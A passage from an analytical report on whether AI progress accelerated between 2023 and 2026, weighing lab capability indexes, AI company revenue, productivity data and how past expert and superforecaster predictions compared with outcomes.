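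According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of the gain came from AI. Growth in inputs and help from AI also overlap as explanations, and both could correctly describe the same event. If a researcher uses $2,400 of agent time in a day, an economist adding up inputs could count the $2,400 as spending on computing power, while METR would count the resulting work as help from AI.

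The records of Anthropic's rivals show a smaller change or none. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

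Weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported at the end of November. The term means that AI helps to build its successors, but people use it for anything from a coding assistant to a system that designs the next model alone. His remark may therefore be compatible with the October report, if AI was contributing a lot but the pace hadn't changed. The report is stronger evidence about pace because it rests on a measured trend.

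OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, according to iXBT. Epoch AI publicly estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two figures cover different models and dates.

A second OpenAI record shows a much sharper change. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the models' error in predicting text and code that they hadn't trained on. On the main test set, the error was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better. The error then fell steeply in 2026, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results.

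This measure covers only the first stage of training, so it misses most of what reasoning models gained between 2023 and 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. Still, OpenAI attributed the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, even though it could have given its own agents more of the credit.

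Some of Anthropic's speed-up may also come from catching up with the leaders. Naam and Todd both mention that its models used to trail them on Epoch AI's index, and a company can close such a gap without advancing the frontier any faster. But by autumn 2026 Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI on that index, so catching up can't explain much growth after that.

Even if AI's help with research does explain the speed-up, the speed-up may not sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) models the feedback loop in which better AI makes research more productive, which in turn improves AI. For example, if a 10% gain in AI's abilities makes research 5% more productive, and this produces a further 3% gain in abilities, the next round adds only 0.9%, and the total gain levels off at about 14%. Wu's rough calculation suggests that the loop is too weak to sustain an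 acceleration but is getting stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to do so.

For the three-year claim, the cause of the faster pace matters less than how long it has lasted. Suppose progress was steady from 2012 until December 2025 and then doubled in pace everywhere, not just at Anthropic. The last three years would include four ordinary years' worth of progress, or 26% of the total, compared with 21% at a constant pace. If the pace had also doubled at the start of those three years, the share would be 42%. One very fast year can't match the progress of 11 earlier years unless the pace increases by far more than METR found.

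### Revenue and users

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any index of capability. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year at the end of 2023, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic was earning a small fraction of that. By July 2026 the two companies together were earning $100 billion a year, by Todd's count, so about 98% of that revenue was added within the last three years.

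Growth in total revenue sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to make up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at $1 billion and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd therefore doubts that the recent rate will last, now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

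A sale shows when a customer decided to buy, which can be long after the ability appeared. This is true even if money is the least bad summary of AI's progress, as Lewis thinks. ChatGPT reached a vast public within weeks of its launch, although developers had been able to use similar models for months. The main change was a free chat window. By September 2026 OpenAI's products had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Many of them were using abilities that earlier models already had.

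Revenue also leaves out most of the earlier progress. AlexNet and AlphaGo were breakthroughs in capability that nobody bought as products. Google and Meta earned a great deal from using machine learning to choose advertisements and rank posts long before 2023, but none of that money appears in the accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic. Revenue charts for those two companies start close to zero because the companies were new.

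Falling prices also make revenue harder to interpret. At the average fall of 13-fold a year, the same work costs a thirteenth as much a year later. Revenue can then rise only if customers buy far more work or pay for better models, and revenue alone doesn't show which happened.

The wider economy has changed much less. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, from early 2026, cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work. It puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found rapid adoption but only a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes.

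These figures are weak evidence against a large gain in capability, just as revenue is weak evidence for one. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, argued that product development and adoption, not capability, limit AI's economic effects. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

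Carollo and colleagues also found that most American firms don't use AI or don't use it very intensively. AI companies' revenue could therefore keep rising for years even if their models stopped improving, as firms began paying for things that AI could already do in 2026.

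## Forecasts and expert surprise

Old predictions offer a way to check AI's pace without adding up revenue or building an index. If progress sped up after 2023, people who extrapolated the earlier pace should have underestimated it by more than before. If their predictions were just as far below the actual results before 2024, the more likely explanation is that people usually underestimate AI, whatever its pace.

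### Large misses before 2024

In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top player on equal terms. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

Forecasts for MATH, a set of competition-style problems, are better documented. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score in each of the next four years. The record at the time was 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than one. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he writes that the forecasters had considered the first year's results very unlikely. They had also expected 57% on MMLU, where the best model reached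 68%. Progress fell short of the forecasts only on a test of recognising deliberately altered images.

A forecast can miss by this much even when progress is steady. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rise by one unit a year, starting from a score of 2%. The yearly scores are then 2%, 5%, 13%, 29% and 53%. Someone who saw the first two scores and kept adding three points a year would predict 14% for the fifth and be surprised by 53%.

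Forecasters could also have looked at how quickly scores rose on earlier tests. A reader of Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, recalled that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its launch. The reader thought mathematics might be especially prone to such jumps, because a model that becomes reliable at elementary algebra can suddenly attempt many more problems.

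### How researchers moved their dates

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could fully automate every occupation.

| Survey | Answers analysed | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
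| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for every task come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Some accounts of the 2022 survey give 2060 instead of 2059.

Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' forecast date for every task moved by only two years, despite AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3. It then moved by 12 years between mid-2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by another five years by December 2024. The biggest revision came before the three-year window opened, but no round of the survey has yet covered 2025 or 2026.

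The dates themselves deserve little trust. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 researchers put the date for every job 69 years after the date for every task. The gap was still 56 years in the latest round, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why it is so large. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement calls, which add more uncertainty.

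Changes between rounds are more informative, because AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions the same. However, the 2023 survey drew its respondents from six conferences and journals instead of two. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

In a small, more recent poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That standard is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply, so the poll's results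 can't be added to the table.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were almost the only ones who expected too much. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

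Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
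| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's predictions on the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by even more. However, his forecast that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

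One of the most accurate predictions was *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that described exceptionally fast progress. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

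The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 21 months after the survey. Researchers who gave a date 30 years away may have meant little more than that they couldn't see how it would be done, but Todd, who follows the field closely, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

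Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a pace midway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, when steady progress would have doubled the score in both cases. Only the first error is evidence of a faster pace, because the second would have led him to forecast too little progress in any period.

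The recent misses also look much like the one on MATH. Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and the best score was 94% about 13 months after his forecast. Progress was four to five times as fast as he expected, and the same was true for Steinhardt's forecasters on MATH in 2021–22. Two tests are weak evidence, especially as both are famous for progress that beat expectations, but they don't suggest that forecasters are more surprised than they used to be.

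The 2026 panel of AI100, a long-running study of AI and its effects, noted that few people had predicted the current state of AI even five years earlier. The panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). That would be odd if people extrapolated well, because they would already expect progress at that pace.

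### A December forecast out of date by March

*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a METR researcher's forecast that underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, the researcher predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and the researcher raised that estimate slightly in case progress had sped up.

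Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The researcher didn't take that number literally but thought it significant that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, each at least once. The researcher's new guess for December was over 100 hours. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure reliably, and Todd estimated its true horizon at around 40 hours.

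The same January predictions included a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the prediction extended the trend by one more year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn, almost exactly on that trend. A forecaster who assumed the post-2024 pace would not have been surprised by the index in 2026. This is evidence against a further acceleration during the year, at least across the skills the index covers.

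The researcher suggests a reason why the time horizon might rise faster than ability. Ten people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can split a month-long software project into parts. Similarly, a test of 100 half-minute sums takes 50 minutes but is no harder than its hardest sum. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might also manage year-long projects, so a modest improvement in ability would sharply increase its time horizon. The researcher doubts this would fully work, because people on a real project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

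Costa argues that a forecast with a date is always partly a forecast about a particular measuring system. The 24-hour prediction is an example, because METR's tasks couldn't be used to determine exactly when AI reached 24 hours.

Even a reliable forecasting error measures only the difference between what happened and what someone expected. If AI's yearly gains had doubled in December 2023, anyone who assumed the old pace would have been badly wrong, although only about a third of the progress since 2012 would be recent. In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. That would triple the pace, while the three-year claim requires about a 3.7-fold increase if earlier progress was steady.

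### Predictions that came too early

In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, truck driving was the only task whose expected date moved noticeably later, according to the lecture slides *Thousand Authors*. This fits METR's later finding that self-driving software improved much more slowly than AI for programming.

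AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. The only success was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were all too optimistic about AI:

- Geoffrey Hinton, of the AlexNet team, expected it to surpass radiologists by 2021.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
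- Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The last verdict is debatable, since many programmers were already using agents that year.

The Ledger and Todd reach opposite conclusions largely because they grade different predictions. The Ledger picks the most prominent ones, which tend to be bold, whereas LEAP asks a whole panel for numerical forecasts on measures chosen in advance. Some forecasts also kept pace with AI progress. Forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, in 2025. By the middle of that year, a model had passed the median human expert, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.

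### Fast capabilities, slower effects

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. That forecast is compatible with expecting rapid technical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found safe ways to shorten them.

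Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected leading agents' papers. One round of rejections can't show that the gap is growing, and agents may be improving at such work without yet reaching the standard for publication. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

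A forecast needs a clear rule for deciding who was right, so forecasters mostly predict benchmark scores, solved problems and sums of money. The benchmarks and solved problems are mostly tasks with checkable answers. If AI has improved fastest on such tasks, the forecasting record is weighted toward the areas of fastest progress. There is no comparable record of predictions about how well AI would choose a research question or judge an argument, so nobody can tell whether progress on those tasks has surprised people.
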